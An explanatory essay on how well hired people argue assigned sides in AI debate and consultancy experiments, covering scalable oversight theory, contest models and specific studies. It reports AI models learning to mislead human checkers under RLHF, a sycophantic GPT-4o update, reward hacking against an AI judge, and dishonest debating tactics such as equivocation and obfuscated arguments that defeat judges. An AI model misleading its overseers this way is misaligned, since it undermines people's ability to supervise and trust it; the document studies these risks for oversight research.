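# How well people argue assigned positions, and what this means for AI debate and persuasion research

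## What assigned-side advocacy is and why oversight research uses it

Assigned-side advocacy is arguing for a position that someone else has chosen, regardless of what you believe. Barristers do it for their clients, and students do it in debating competitions, where the organisers assign the sides. AI safety researchers have borrowed the practice. They pay people to defend an answer or an opinion, then measure how often those people convince someone else. An *advocate* is any person or AI that argues an assigned side. The *judge* is a person or model that knows less about the question than the advocates do, and decides after reading their arguments.

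Researchers use these experiments as evidence in two larger disputes, over whether debate between AI systems could help people supervise them and whether AI is already more persuasive than people. In both disputes, the conclusions depend a good deal on how well the hired people argued.

### The oversight problem

Developers train language models partly on human approval. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that score well. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but when they can't, training rewards whatever looks right to them. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), an account of experiments at OpenAI, compares this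 to hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and basing their pay on how good the answers look to a layperson, which would give the physicist little reason to get them right.

*Scalable oversight* usually means supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot check without help. This is no longer a remote concern. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a loosely specified analysis, where even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly.

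Training a model on user approval has already gone wrong in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings probably helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Small trials before the launch had looked good because users liked the model.

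The experimental evidence is shakier. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people working under time limits to check a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. After training, the checkers accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18.3 in programming, while the models had barely become more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that, in the reading task, the reward model was never given the story, and the model in training was given so little of it that some 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. When they restored the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent in the one setting they rebuilt.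 They did not repeat the human checks, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. How strongly ordinary training leads models to mislead people remains unsettled.

### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems debate each other. Both receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner based on which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game against copies of themselves, much as they have trained programs to play Go.

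In the paper's example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way. The first system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, so neither has to list every consideration about beaches, flights and weather. A strong opponent will pick the most damaging line of attack, so an answer that survives it would probably survive the others.

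All this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors treat this as an empirical claim that must be tested in each setting. They also prove a result about idealised judges and perfect players, but offer it only as an analogy.

*Consultancy* is the usual comparison. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge questions a single advocate, the consultant, and the experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half of the time and an incorrect one the other half. In the holiday case, a lone adviser told to recommend Bali would talk about the beaches and mention the passport only if the traveller thought to ask. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since in both a non-expert deals with one unreliable expert. Consultancy also resembles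 everyday chatbot use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy, since the two are in much the same position.

The main measure in both protocols is *judge accuracy*, the share of questions on which the judge ends up favouring the correct answer. If accuracy is higher in debate than in consultancy, having an opponent presumably helped.

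### Why people took the debaters' place

In 2018 no AI system could argue well enough in ordinary language to test the proposal, so Irving and colleagues began with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and each committed to a digit, one correct and one wrong. They then took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that served as the judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels. When the two programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images. The team also built a website where people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest side usually won in informal play.

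In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) turned this improvisation into a research programme. They argued that much of the uncertainty about debate concerns human psychology: whether people are good enough judges, and whether hearing both sides corrects their biases or makes them worse. Researchers could study these questions without waiting for better AI by running social science experiments in which people replace both AI debaters and the judge remains human. If debate failed, it would be better to find out while there was still time to try something else.

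Their conditions for a useful experiment are strict, and some are in tension with each other. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the false one must be plausible. The judge needs a few facts to check, but the complete proof must be too long to fit into the debate. The setting should also hide signs that a person is lying, such as tone of voice or a long pause, because an AI might show none of them.

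The debaters must also know more than the judge. Hired debaters are generally no smarter than their judges, so experimenters create an *information gap* by letting the debaters read a story or see a picture that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues had described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". This substitute is convenient, but Michael and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the results extend to gaps in reasoning or persuasive skill.

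The original reason for using people no longer applies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known questions in science and technology. Human judges answered each question before and after reading the arguments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and did not improve with consultancy. Human advocacy still matters because the earlier case for debate relies heavily on it, and researchers also use it for other purposes.

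### Why experimenters assign the sides

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, the AI debaters choose what to argue for and may both choose the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. The researchers hope that training will lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They note that this freedom to choose sets their proposal apart from courtrooms and competitive debate.

Yet in their own experiments they assigned one side to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that humans may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that machines are not. Two people free to choose might both pick the right answer, and the experiment would then not show whether a lie could have won. Michael and colleagues assigned answers for a similar reason. Because one side was certain to be wrong, they could test whether a judge who had not read the story could tell which.

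In this practice, the *honest advocate* is the one assigned the correct answer, and the *dishonest advocate* is the one assigned an incorrect answer. The terms describe the assignment, not the advocate's character or beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) notes that a debater on the true side need not believe it, and one who sincerely believes the false side may defend it just as well.

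Assignment also fixes the starting point at 50 per cent. Suppose that a consultant could choose freely and chose correctly nine times in ten. A judge who believed everything would then score 90 per cent without weighing a single argument. Now give the consultant the correct answer only half of the time. If the judge sides with an honest consultant with probability *h* and with a dishonest one with probability *d*, judge accuracy is

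½*h* + ½(1 − *d*).

A judge that always believes the consultant (*h* = *d* = 1) is right half the time, the same as tossing a coin, and can do better only by believing honest consultants more often than dishonest ones. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore ran their consultancies for both the correct and the incorrect answer. The precaution was sensible, given Julian Michael's remark in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in those experiments believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. A judge that believed the consultant that often whichever side it heard would be right exactly 50 per cent of the time.

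None of this helps if the judge already knows the answer. Michael and colleagues therefore took their questions from old science fiction stories, and in 91 per cent of their debates the judge started out giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

Assigning sides also makes these experiments less realistic. Half of the consultants, and one debater in every pair, must make a case that a truthful system would never make, whereas a real model may well be right more than half of the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested "open" versions in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. The AI judge found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong, but was much better at noticing wrong choices in open debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking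 in RLAIF*, did not assign answers. They had a model solve a mathematics problem and a copy of it criticise the solution. Training in this way made the model less prone to exploit the errors of a weaker AI judge. Findings about people who defend assigned falsehoods may carry over only partly to such methods.

### Three uses of human advocacy

How good an advocate has to be depends on what the researchers want the advocacy for.

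The most demanding use of assigned-side advocacy is as a stand-in for a strong AI. Michael and colleagues describe their human debaters as a proxy for future, powerful systems. Such a system would have had a lot of practice at persuading its judge, so average human performance is of limited interest. Irving and Askell ask whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and they warn that in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters, honesty might win simply because nobody had learned to lie well. Debaters on both sides therefore need to play close to the best possible strategy. No experiment can fully establish that they do, since participants may have missed a better one.

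Human arguments also serve as training data. Michael and colleagues released their debates for this purpose, and Wen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the answers and arguments in that collection before applying RLHF. Arguments used for imitation seem to need only competence and variety, since later training can improve on them. The standard is higher for data that teach a model to judge, because a model trained only on poorly argued falsehoods gets no practice with well-argued ones.

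The third use is as a *human baseline*, the human performance that researchers compare with an AI system's. Studies of persuasion usually compare *persuasive effects*, meaning the shift in an audience's attitude relative to a control group, in percentage points. The advocates need not be near optimal, but their skill and preparation must match the claim. For example, a comparison with people who quickly wrote a paragraph can show that AI persuades better than such people, but not that it persuades better than a campaign professional with a week to prepare.

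Other fields of AI evaluation have begun to write such requirements down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how much time and what resources human participants had and, for full credit, how they were motivated. It says that a poorly prepared human sample may produce an artificially low baseline and so overstate the risk from a model. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took care to prepare their human sample for *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments. They recruited 24 experienced researchers, paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading, had at least two attempt every task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

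### Skill, effort and incentive

An advocate can argue badly for lack of skill, effort or incentive. Skill is what the advocate could do when trying their hardest, such as finding the telling evidence, foreseeing the reply, and keeping a false account consistent under questioning. Effort is the time and attention the advocate spends. Incentive is what the advocate stands to gain by succeeding, for instance through a *performance bonus*, which is pay that depends on convincing the judge or the audience. A bonus may increase effort, but it will not quickly give a novice the skill of a trial lawyer.

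Defending the truth and defending a falsehood may also be different skills. Irving and Askell suspected that most scientists and other specialists are practised only in the first, with possible exceptions in law, politics and philosophy.

Researchers have hired several kinds of people, who differ in all these respects. Crowdworkers do short tasks from online marketplaces, often lasting only a few minutes. Freelance writers take on longer jobs and write for a living, though they don't necessarily write arguments. Competitive debaters have trained to defend whichever side they are assigned; Michael and colleagues recruited most of theirs from New York University's debate team. Political campaigners and other professionals persuade people for a living.

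Judges and advocates who make too little effort can easily appear to lack skill. Barnes and colleagues first planned to collect verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's task marketplace, but worried that even workers screened for ability would rush. They switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spend about an hour on a debate. The debates still did not work reliably, so lack of effort was evidently not the only problem.

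The effect of weak advocacy on a study's results depends on which advocate is weak. Irving and Askell worried most that researchers would judge a method sound when it was not, which could happen if people were worse at lying than at telling the truth, because they disliked lying or lacked practice. An honest advocate who overlooks the decisive passage instead makes debate look worse than it is. A weak dishonest consultant makes consultancy look safe, which hides part of debate's advantage. In persuasion studies, human participants who argue half-heartedly make the AI look better by comparison. Interpreting the evidence therefore requires knowing how good the advocates researchers hire are, and in which direction their weakness would bias the results.

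## Theory: how advocates' skill and effort change what a judge concludes

Predicting the direction of a bias requires a theory of how judges get from arguments to verdicts. Computer scientists have worked out what perfect debaters could achieve in front of a judge with limited abilities. Economists have studied how the reward for winning affects how much information advocates gather.

### What the theory of debate assumes

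To show what debate could do in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H. It reads a question q and the debaters' statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". H has to be fast: the number of steps it takes may grow only as a fixed power of the length of its input (computer scientists call this polynomial time). One debater wants a 1, the other wants a 0, and they speak in turn. The first debater can force a win if

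∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on until H returns "true". With a polynomial number of turns, questions of this form make up the class PSPACE, the set of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If both sides play optimally, H can therefore settle questions that seem far too hard for it to answer alone.

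Suppose, for example, that one debater states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After 20 halvings the dispute is about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, which is easy.

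The theorem establishes that the honest side has a winning strategy, but an honest debater who fails to find it can still lose. A careful liar will put the error in only one half each time. If the opponent ever challenges the wrong half, the liar can answer truthfully from then on and win. An opponent with a 95 per cent chance of picking the right half at each step has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through all 20 steps. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 82 per cent.

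The original theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer needs only limited computing time. If that debater plays the right strategy, it has the higher expected payoff whatever strategy the opponent uses.

Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that near-optimal debaters, though they would sometimes miss arguments, would not deliberately mislead the judge, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* adds that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training against the judge's verdicts has brought the debaters to stable strategies. People who argue a few cases for a fee have had no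 comparable training.

The other assumption, that lies are harder to defend than to refute, also depends on skill. In Irving and colleagues' example from the cat-or-dog game, the honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims that the photograph shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. This reply defeats the lie, but a less skilled or more hurried player might not have thought of it.

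Irving and colleagues also need the debaters to be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger liar may tell lies that the other side cannot refute. Two copies of the same AI system are automatically equal, but two people hired to debate may not be.

### Why paying for two biased accounts can make sense

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker can trust people with a stake in the decision. In their model, these people can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. For example, a seller might hold a certificate that rates a car's safety from one to five stars. A seller with five stars shows it. A shrewd buyer therefore takes silence to mean four stars or fewer, so a seller with four stars shows it too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until only a seller with one star has nothing to gain by showing the certificate.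 The buyer thus learns the rating from a single biased source, without any competition between sellers.

This works only if the buyer knows that such ratings exist and understands what the seller wants. A judge who has not read the story is worse off than that buyer. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition does not generally make up for a decision maker's lack of information or sophistication, but that it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debaters' interests are completely opposed, since one wins exactly when the other loses. The ban on falsifying facts also has a counterpart in debate. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the software highlights verbatim quotations from the story, so a debater can choose a misleading passage but can't invent one.

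The model also fits hired advocates less well because its parties already have their facts. In *Sequential Advocacy* by Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), as in much of the later literature, people have to work to find the facts. Debaters have the story in front of them, but they still have to notice the passage that matters. If they often miss it, the judge can infer much less from their silence. A judge who treats an unanswered point as a concession will then penalize an honest advocate who only skimmed the text.

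The cost of searching for evidence is central to *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), which explains why two partisans may be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator. Beniers and colleagues restate the model with a minister who can raise a budget, cut it or leave it unchanged. The minister raises it if the only evidence supports a rise, cuts it if the only evidence supports a cut, and leaves it unchanged if there is evidence for both or neither. Searching for either kind of evidence costs K and succeeds with probability x. Because no outsider could verify the quality of the evidence, a contract cannot reward it, and pay has to depend on the decision.

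Suppose that a single investigator earns w whenever the budget changes. If the investigator searches on one side only, the chance of a change is x. If the investigator searches on both sides, it is 2x(1 − x), because two findings cancel each other out. The second search therefore adds only x(1 − 2x) to the chance of being paid, and the investigator will do it only if

w ≥ K / [x(1 − 2x)].

If x is one half or more, no bonus is large enough. Paying the investigator when the budget stays unchanged would make matters worse, since the investigator can get that result by doing nothing.

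Suppose instead that one advocate earns w only if the budget rises and another earns w only if it falls. When both search, each wins with probability x(1 − x), so a bonus of K / [x(1 − x)] is enough. If K = $10 and x = 0.3, the neutral investigator needs a bonus of $83.33 and earns $35 on average for work that costs $20. The two advocates need $47.62 each and together earn $20 on average, which just covers their costs.

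This argument for advocacy requires a bonus large enough to make the advocates search for evidence. If the minister in this example offered each advocate $20, neither would search, and the budget would stay unchanged for lack of evidence. The argument does not require anyone to be good at exposing lies.

Beniers and colleagues split the search into two periods and show that an early finding by one advocate can discourage the other, who can then at best restore the status quo. To keep both searching, the minister must also reward a return to the status quo, which means paying the advocates more than is needed to compensate them for their effort. Similarly, a bonus for outright victory may give a debater little reason to work hard on the next reply once the opponent has produced a telling quotation.

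A debater who is behind may also gamble. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a losing player starts a large fight because only the result counts. In a debate, the losing side might search for a subtle argument, but it might equally make a misleading claim. Michael and colleagues scored their debaters by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. Under this rule, a debater scores −1 if the judge ends at 50 per cent, but averages −1.74 if the judge is equally likely to end at 90 or 10 per cent. The rule therefore discourages gambling and gives a losing debater some reason to keep the judge's probability from falling further.

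### A contest model

Neither theory gives the honest side's chance of winning when both advocates make some effort but play imperfectly. Economists who study lawsuits use contest models to calculate it. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) modeled success in court as depending on the true degree of fault and each side's effort. The numbers in the version below are chosen to illustrate how the model behaves.

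Let e_h be the honest advocate's effort and e_d the dishonest advocate's. The honest side wins with probability

p = θe_h / (θe_h + e_d),

where θ is the advantage of truth. If θ = 1, the truth gives no advantage. If θ = 4 and the two make equal efforts, the honest side wins four times in five.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, show that such a formula can arise from a judge who starts with even odds, updates on the relative strength of the evidence, and then chooses each side with a probability equal to the resulting belief that it is right. In their model, the strength of the evidence is φ times effort for the side with the truth and 1 − φ times effort for the other, so θ = φ/(1 − φ), and θ = 4 corresponds to φ = 0.8. Unlike Milgrom and Roberts's shrewd buyer, this judge takes evidence at face value and never asks why one side has more of it.

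Suppose that each unit of effort costs one dollar, and that the advocates receive performance bonuses of V_h and V_d if they win. The honest advocate chooses e_h to maximise pV_h − e_h, and the dishonest advocate chooses e_d to maximise (1 − p)V_d − e_d. Each adds effort until another dollar's worth would bring in exactly one more dollar of expected bonus:

V_h θe_d / (θe_h + e_d)² = 1

V_d θe_h / (θe_h + e_d)² = 1

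Dividing one equation by the other gives

e_h / e_d = V_h / V_d,

and putting this ratio into the formula for p gives

p = θV_h / (θV_h + V_d).

In the model, with θ = 4 and equal bonuses, the honest side wins 80 per cent of the time. If the honest advocate stands to gain $0.10 and the dishonest one $0.50, the honest side wins 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent, of the time. One oversight experiment with hired writers used bonuses of these sizes.

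The size of the bonuses doesn't affect p as long as their ratio stays the same. If the experimenters double both bonuses, both advocates work twice as hard and the judge is right as often as before. According to this theory, low pay distorts a debate only if it is also unequal.

The 44 per cent figure depends heavily on how much effort strengthens a case. If a case's strength grows with the square root of effort, so four times the effort makes it only twice as strong, the same two bonuses give the honest side 64 per cent. Hirshleifer and Osborne likewise conclude that whether a court achieves justice depends on how decisive effort is relative to true fault.

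The equations also give each advocate's effort, which is p(1 − p) times that advocate's own bonus. If both bonuses equal V, each side's effort is 0.25V when θ = 1 and 0.16V when θ = 4. Advocates therefore put less effort into clear questions, since the likely winner can relax with little risk and the likely loser has little to gain by trying. Lazy arguments on easy questions may be weak evidence of how the same people would argue harder ones.

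A less secure prediction is that, if θ = 4, halving only the dishonest advocate's bonus also lowers the honest advocate's effort, from 0.16V to about 0.10V. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey find the opposite in a model where two adversaries pay to gather public information. When information becomes costlier for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more. Their laboratory participants behaved much as the model predicted, with mistakes in about 15 per cent of cases. Whether weak opposition reduces an honest advocate's effort seems to depend on details that the contest formula leaves out.

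If the honest advocate is twice as skilled, and so gets twice as much out of each hour as the dishonest one, the effect is the same as doubling θ. An honest side that wins 80 per cent of debates with equal bonuses may therefore have an advantage of θ = 4 over an equally skilled opponent, or an advantage of only θ = 2 and twice the skill. The win rate alone can't show whether lies on that question are hard to defend or the people defending them are bad at it. A dislike of lying makes dishonest effort more unpleasant, which has the same effect in the formula as a smaller bonus for the dishonest advocate.

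The model's largest omission is base pay. With bonuses of $0.10 and $0.50 and θ = 4, the model predicts that the honest advocate would spend about 2.5 cents' worth of effort and the dishonest one about 12 cents' worth. At $15 an hour, that is about six seconds and half a minute of work. Six seconds is too short to write an argument, so if people do produce serious work for such bonuses, something else must motivate them. They may feel that they owe real effort in return for an hourly wage, want the employer to hire them again, or take pride in arguing well. Any of these could narrow the gap in effort that unequal bonuses create. Later sections take up the evidence on whether larger bonuses raise effort at all.

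The model also assumes that both advocates know which side is right and how strongly the evidence favours it. An advocate who has misread a story may put too little effort into a winning case or too much into a hopeless one.

### Which way weak advocacy biases the results

The contest model gives a rough idea of how far a weak advocate could distort a study's results.

A weak honest debater makes debate look worse than it is. If θ = 4 and the honest side's case is only half as strong as it should be, its win rate falls from 80 to 67 per cent. Michael and colleagues found signs of this in their human debates. They attribute 46 per cent of the judges' errors to mistakes by the honest debater, such as missing an important argument or quotation, and expect more skilled debaters to avoid such mistakes. That is reasonable, but more skilled opponents would also lie better, so some of the gain might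 disappear.

A weak dishonest advocate has the opposite effect, making both debate and consultancy look safer than they are. If the liar's case is half as strong as it should be, the honest side wins 89 per cent of debates. In consultancy, if clumsy lying lowers the judge's chance of believing a dishonest consultant from 80 to 60 per cent, measured accuracy rises by 10 points, since only half of the consultants are dishonest. Michael and colleagues attribute 52 per cent of the errors in human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. They expect this problem to grow as consultants become more skilled, which would mean that their consultancy result overstates how accurate judges would be when facing a capable liar.

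It is harder to tell whether weak advocates make debate's lead over consultancy look too small or too large, because the same people often argue in both protocols. Suppose that weak liars raise judges' accuracy in consultancy by 10 points. If they raise it by only 5 points in debate, where an opponent would have caught many of the better lies anyway, the experiment understates debate's lead by 5 points. If they raise it by 15, the experiment overstates the lead by 5. Weak honest advocates lower accuracy in both protocols, which leaves the same ambiguity. But every debate has an honest side and only half of the consultancies do, so an equal loss of persuasiveness lowers accuracy by twice as many points in debate.

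When both sides are equally weak, the bias has no fixed sign. In the contest model there is none, because halving the strength of both cases leaves p unchanged. A second model by Skaperdas and Vaidya behaves differently. Each side either finds a convincing piece of evidence or finds nothing, and in the simplest version the honest side wins with probability

½ + ½k(q_h − q_d),

where q_h and q_d are the two sides' chances of finding something and k, which is less than 1, measures how far such evidence moves the judge. Take k = 0.8. If skilled advocates find evidence 80 and 40 per cent of the time, the honest side wins 66 per cent of debates. If weak advocates are half as likely to find anything, it wins only 58 per cent, so their weakness makes debate look worse than it is.

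Other numbers reverse the result. Suppose the true answer is easy to support but a plausible case for the false one takes skill. Weak advocates might then find evidence for the true answer 70 per cent of the time and for the false one 20 per cent of the time, and the honest side would win 70 per cent of debates. With skilled advocates, those rates might rise to 90 and 80 per cent, and the honest side would win only 54 per cent of debates. An experiment with weak advocates would therefore make debate look much safer than it would be with skilled ones.

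Whether skill makes the judge more or less accurate therefore depends on which side gains more from it. Proponents of debate expect the honest side to gain more. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* provides some evidence for this among AI systems, reporting that stronger debaters led to modestly higher judge accuracy. The result might differ for human debaters if they have had little practice at lying.

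## Oversight experiments with contractors and freelance writers

### OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a small team at OpenAI ran debates on physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The debaters had an information advantage because they understood the physics and the judges did not.

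Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They had first planned a more conventional experiment, in which debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters and many crowdworkers would judge each transcript. They would then have compared the workers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan after the trouble with rushed crowdworkers, and with debates that failed even before careful judges. They had also come to doubt that beating a baseline was enough. In theory honesty has a systematic advantage, and they wanted rules that made that advantage plain to everyone taking part.

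The main problem was that dishonest debaters could steer the debate away from the weak points in their own case. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if some parts of the ice were denser than others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to regain control of the exchange. Judges found it hard to track which objections a debater had answered.

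Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion. They broke the problem down incorrectly, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who could only attack this account seemed to do worse than those who had offered their own.

More attentive judges would not necessarily have helped. In an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI alignment, Barnes described a layperson listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. However closely the layperson listens, they can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists can, so the debate rules have to make use of the physicists' knowledge.

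The team therefore replaced free discussion with structured rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote a short argument of two to four claims at the same time, then objected to parts of each other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the subject of the next round. This repeated until the dispute was narrow enough for a judge to settle, and the debater who won the last round won the debate.

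Narrowing the dispute gave dishonest debaters a new way to mislead, because few concepts can be defined precisely in 250 characters. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one step, and the ice and air together when defending the other.

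The team's remedy was cross-examination. The opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it made the original statement, so the copy would not know which meaning had since become convenient. This is possible with an AI system but not with a person. Human debaters could instead go back and replay the debate when an answer surprised their opponent, or bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

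A later rule deducted a small part of a debater's score each time the debater chose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake lies can take several deductions and win the points back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who keeps searching a sound argument finds no mistake and loses the points.

These debates provide little evidence of how well a typical hired advocate argues. Barnes and colleagues thank several contractors by name but do not explain how they chose them or what they paid them. The researchers also did much of the testing themselves, and Barnes played both sides in at least one debate.

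*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, a recruitment notice by Barnes from August 2020, offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. For the dishonest side, Barnes sought volunteers who were good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception", and convinced that a dishonest strategy should win. The notice mentioned prizes for dishonest wins only as a later possibility. The two sides would therefore have differed in selection, training, pay and motivation.

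The debaters' average ability mattered little for the team's purpose. If one dishonest strategy reliably beats honest debaters who play well, that shows the rules are faulty, whoever discovers it. A long run of honest victories would be weaker evidence that the rules work, and Barnes told Filan that human trials were unlikely to give strong assurance about debates between powerful AI systems.

### Obfuscated arguments

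The new rules could not deal with one kind of dishonest argument, which came up in the debate Barnes played alone. The question was how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, Barnes appealed to the Bernoulli principle, which states that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further.

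Barnes, the honest debater, was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the faulty step. A judge might still have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing. But the team wanted each debate to be decided by one small claim, because a judge who has to weigh two large arguments in an unfamiliar field can easily make a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes an argument so long that neither side can find the few errors in it, although both know that the conclusion is false. They also give a recipe. To defend a false answer F, pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as not, and make two claims:

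A is true.

If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then support each claim with two more of the same kind, and so on. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and an honest debater who has to guess at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

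The honest debater can still tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two apart. The original theorem about debate avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. But Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works, and had mostly written the arguments and judged them by eye. Michael and colleagues later found no significant problem with obfuscated arguments in their debates about stories, where debaters could back up their claims with quotations.

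The problem makes it harder to blame a failed debate on weak advocacy. An honest debater who can't find the error may look unskilled or lazy, but more effort would not necessarily help. A better physicist might have found the flaw in the argument about the pipes, but an equally good opponent could have come up with an argument whose flaw was harder to find.

### Freelance writers and hurried judges

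While the OpenAI team looked for strategies that would make debate fail, a group centred on New York University measured whether ordinary arguments by paid writers help readers answer questions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired freelance writers to argue about texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, which was either one that hurried readers had often chosen or one that careful readers had picked as the best decoy.

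Of 112 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork, the researchers invited 26 to take a test, and 24 completed it for $36 each. They studied a set of model arguments, then read a new text and wrote ten arguments about it. Two of the researchers scored these for persuasiveness, clarity and use of evidence, and hired the top 14 writers. Those writers produced the 2,944 arguments in the final collection, half of them for correct answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quoted snippets from the text.

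One question is what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The correct answer is that he did not realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a passage in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and argued that Si cared nothing for symbols of prestige and wanted only enough money to live on. Every quotation is real, and a hurried reader could easily accept the conclusion.

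Writers earned $18 per text, plus a bonus for every judge who chose their answer. The bonus was $0.10 for a correct answer and $0.50 for a wrong one, because the researchers thought wrong answers were harder to argue for convincingly. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per text, and total earnings came to about $21 an hour after fees.

The researchers did not tell the writers which answer was correct until the judges had given their verdicts, so no writer was explicitly asked to lie. However, anyone who had read the whole story could usually work out whether their assigned answer was correct. According to Michael and colleagues, readers without a time limit get about 89 per cent of the hard questions in this collection right.

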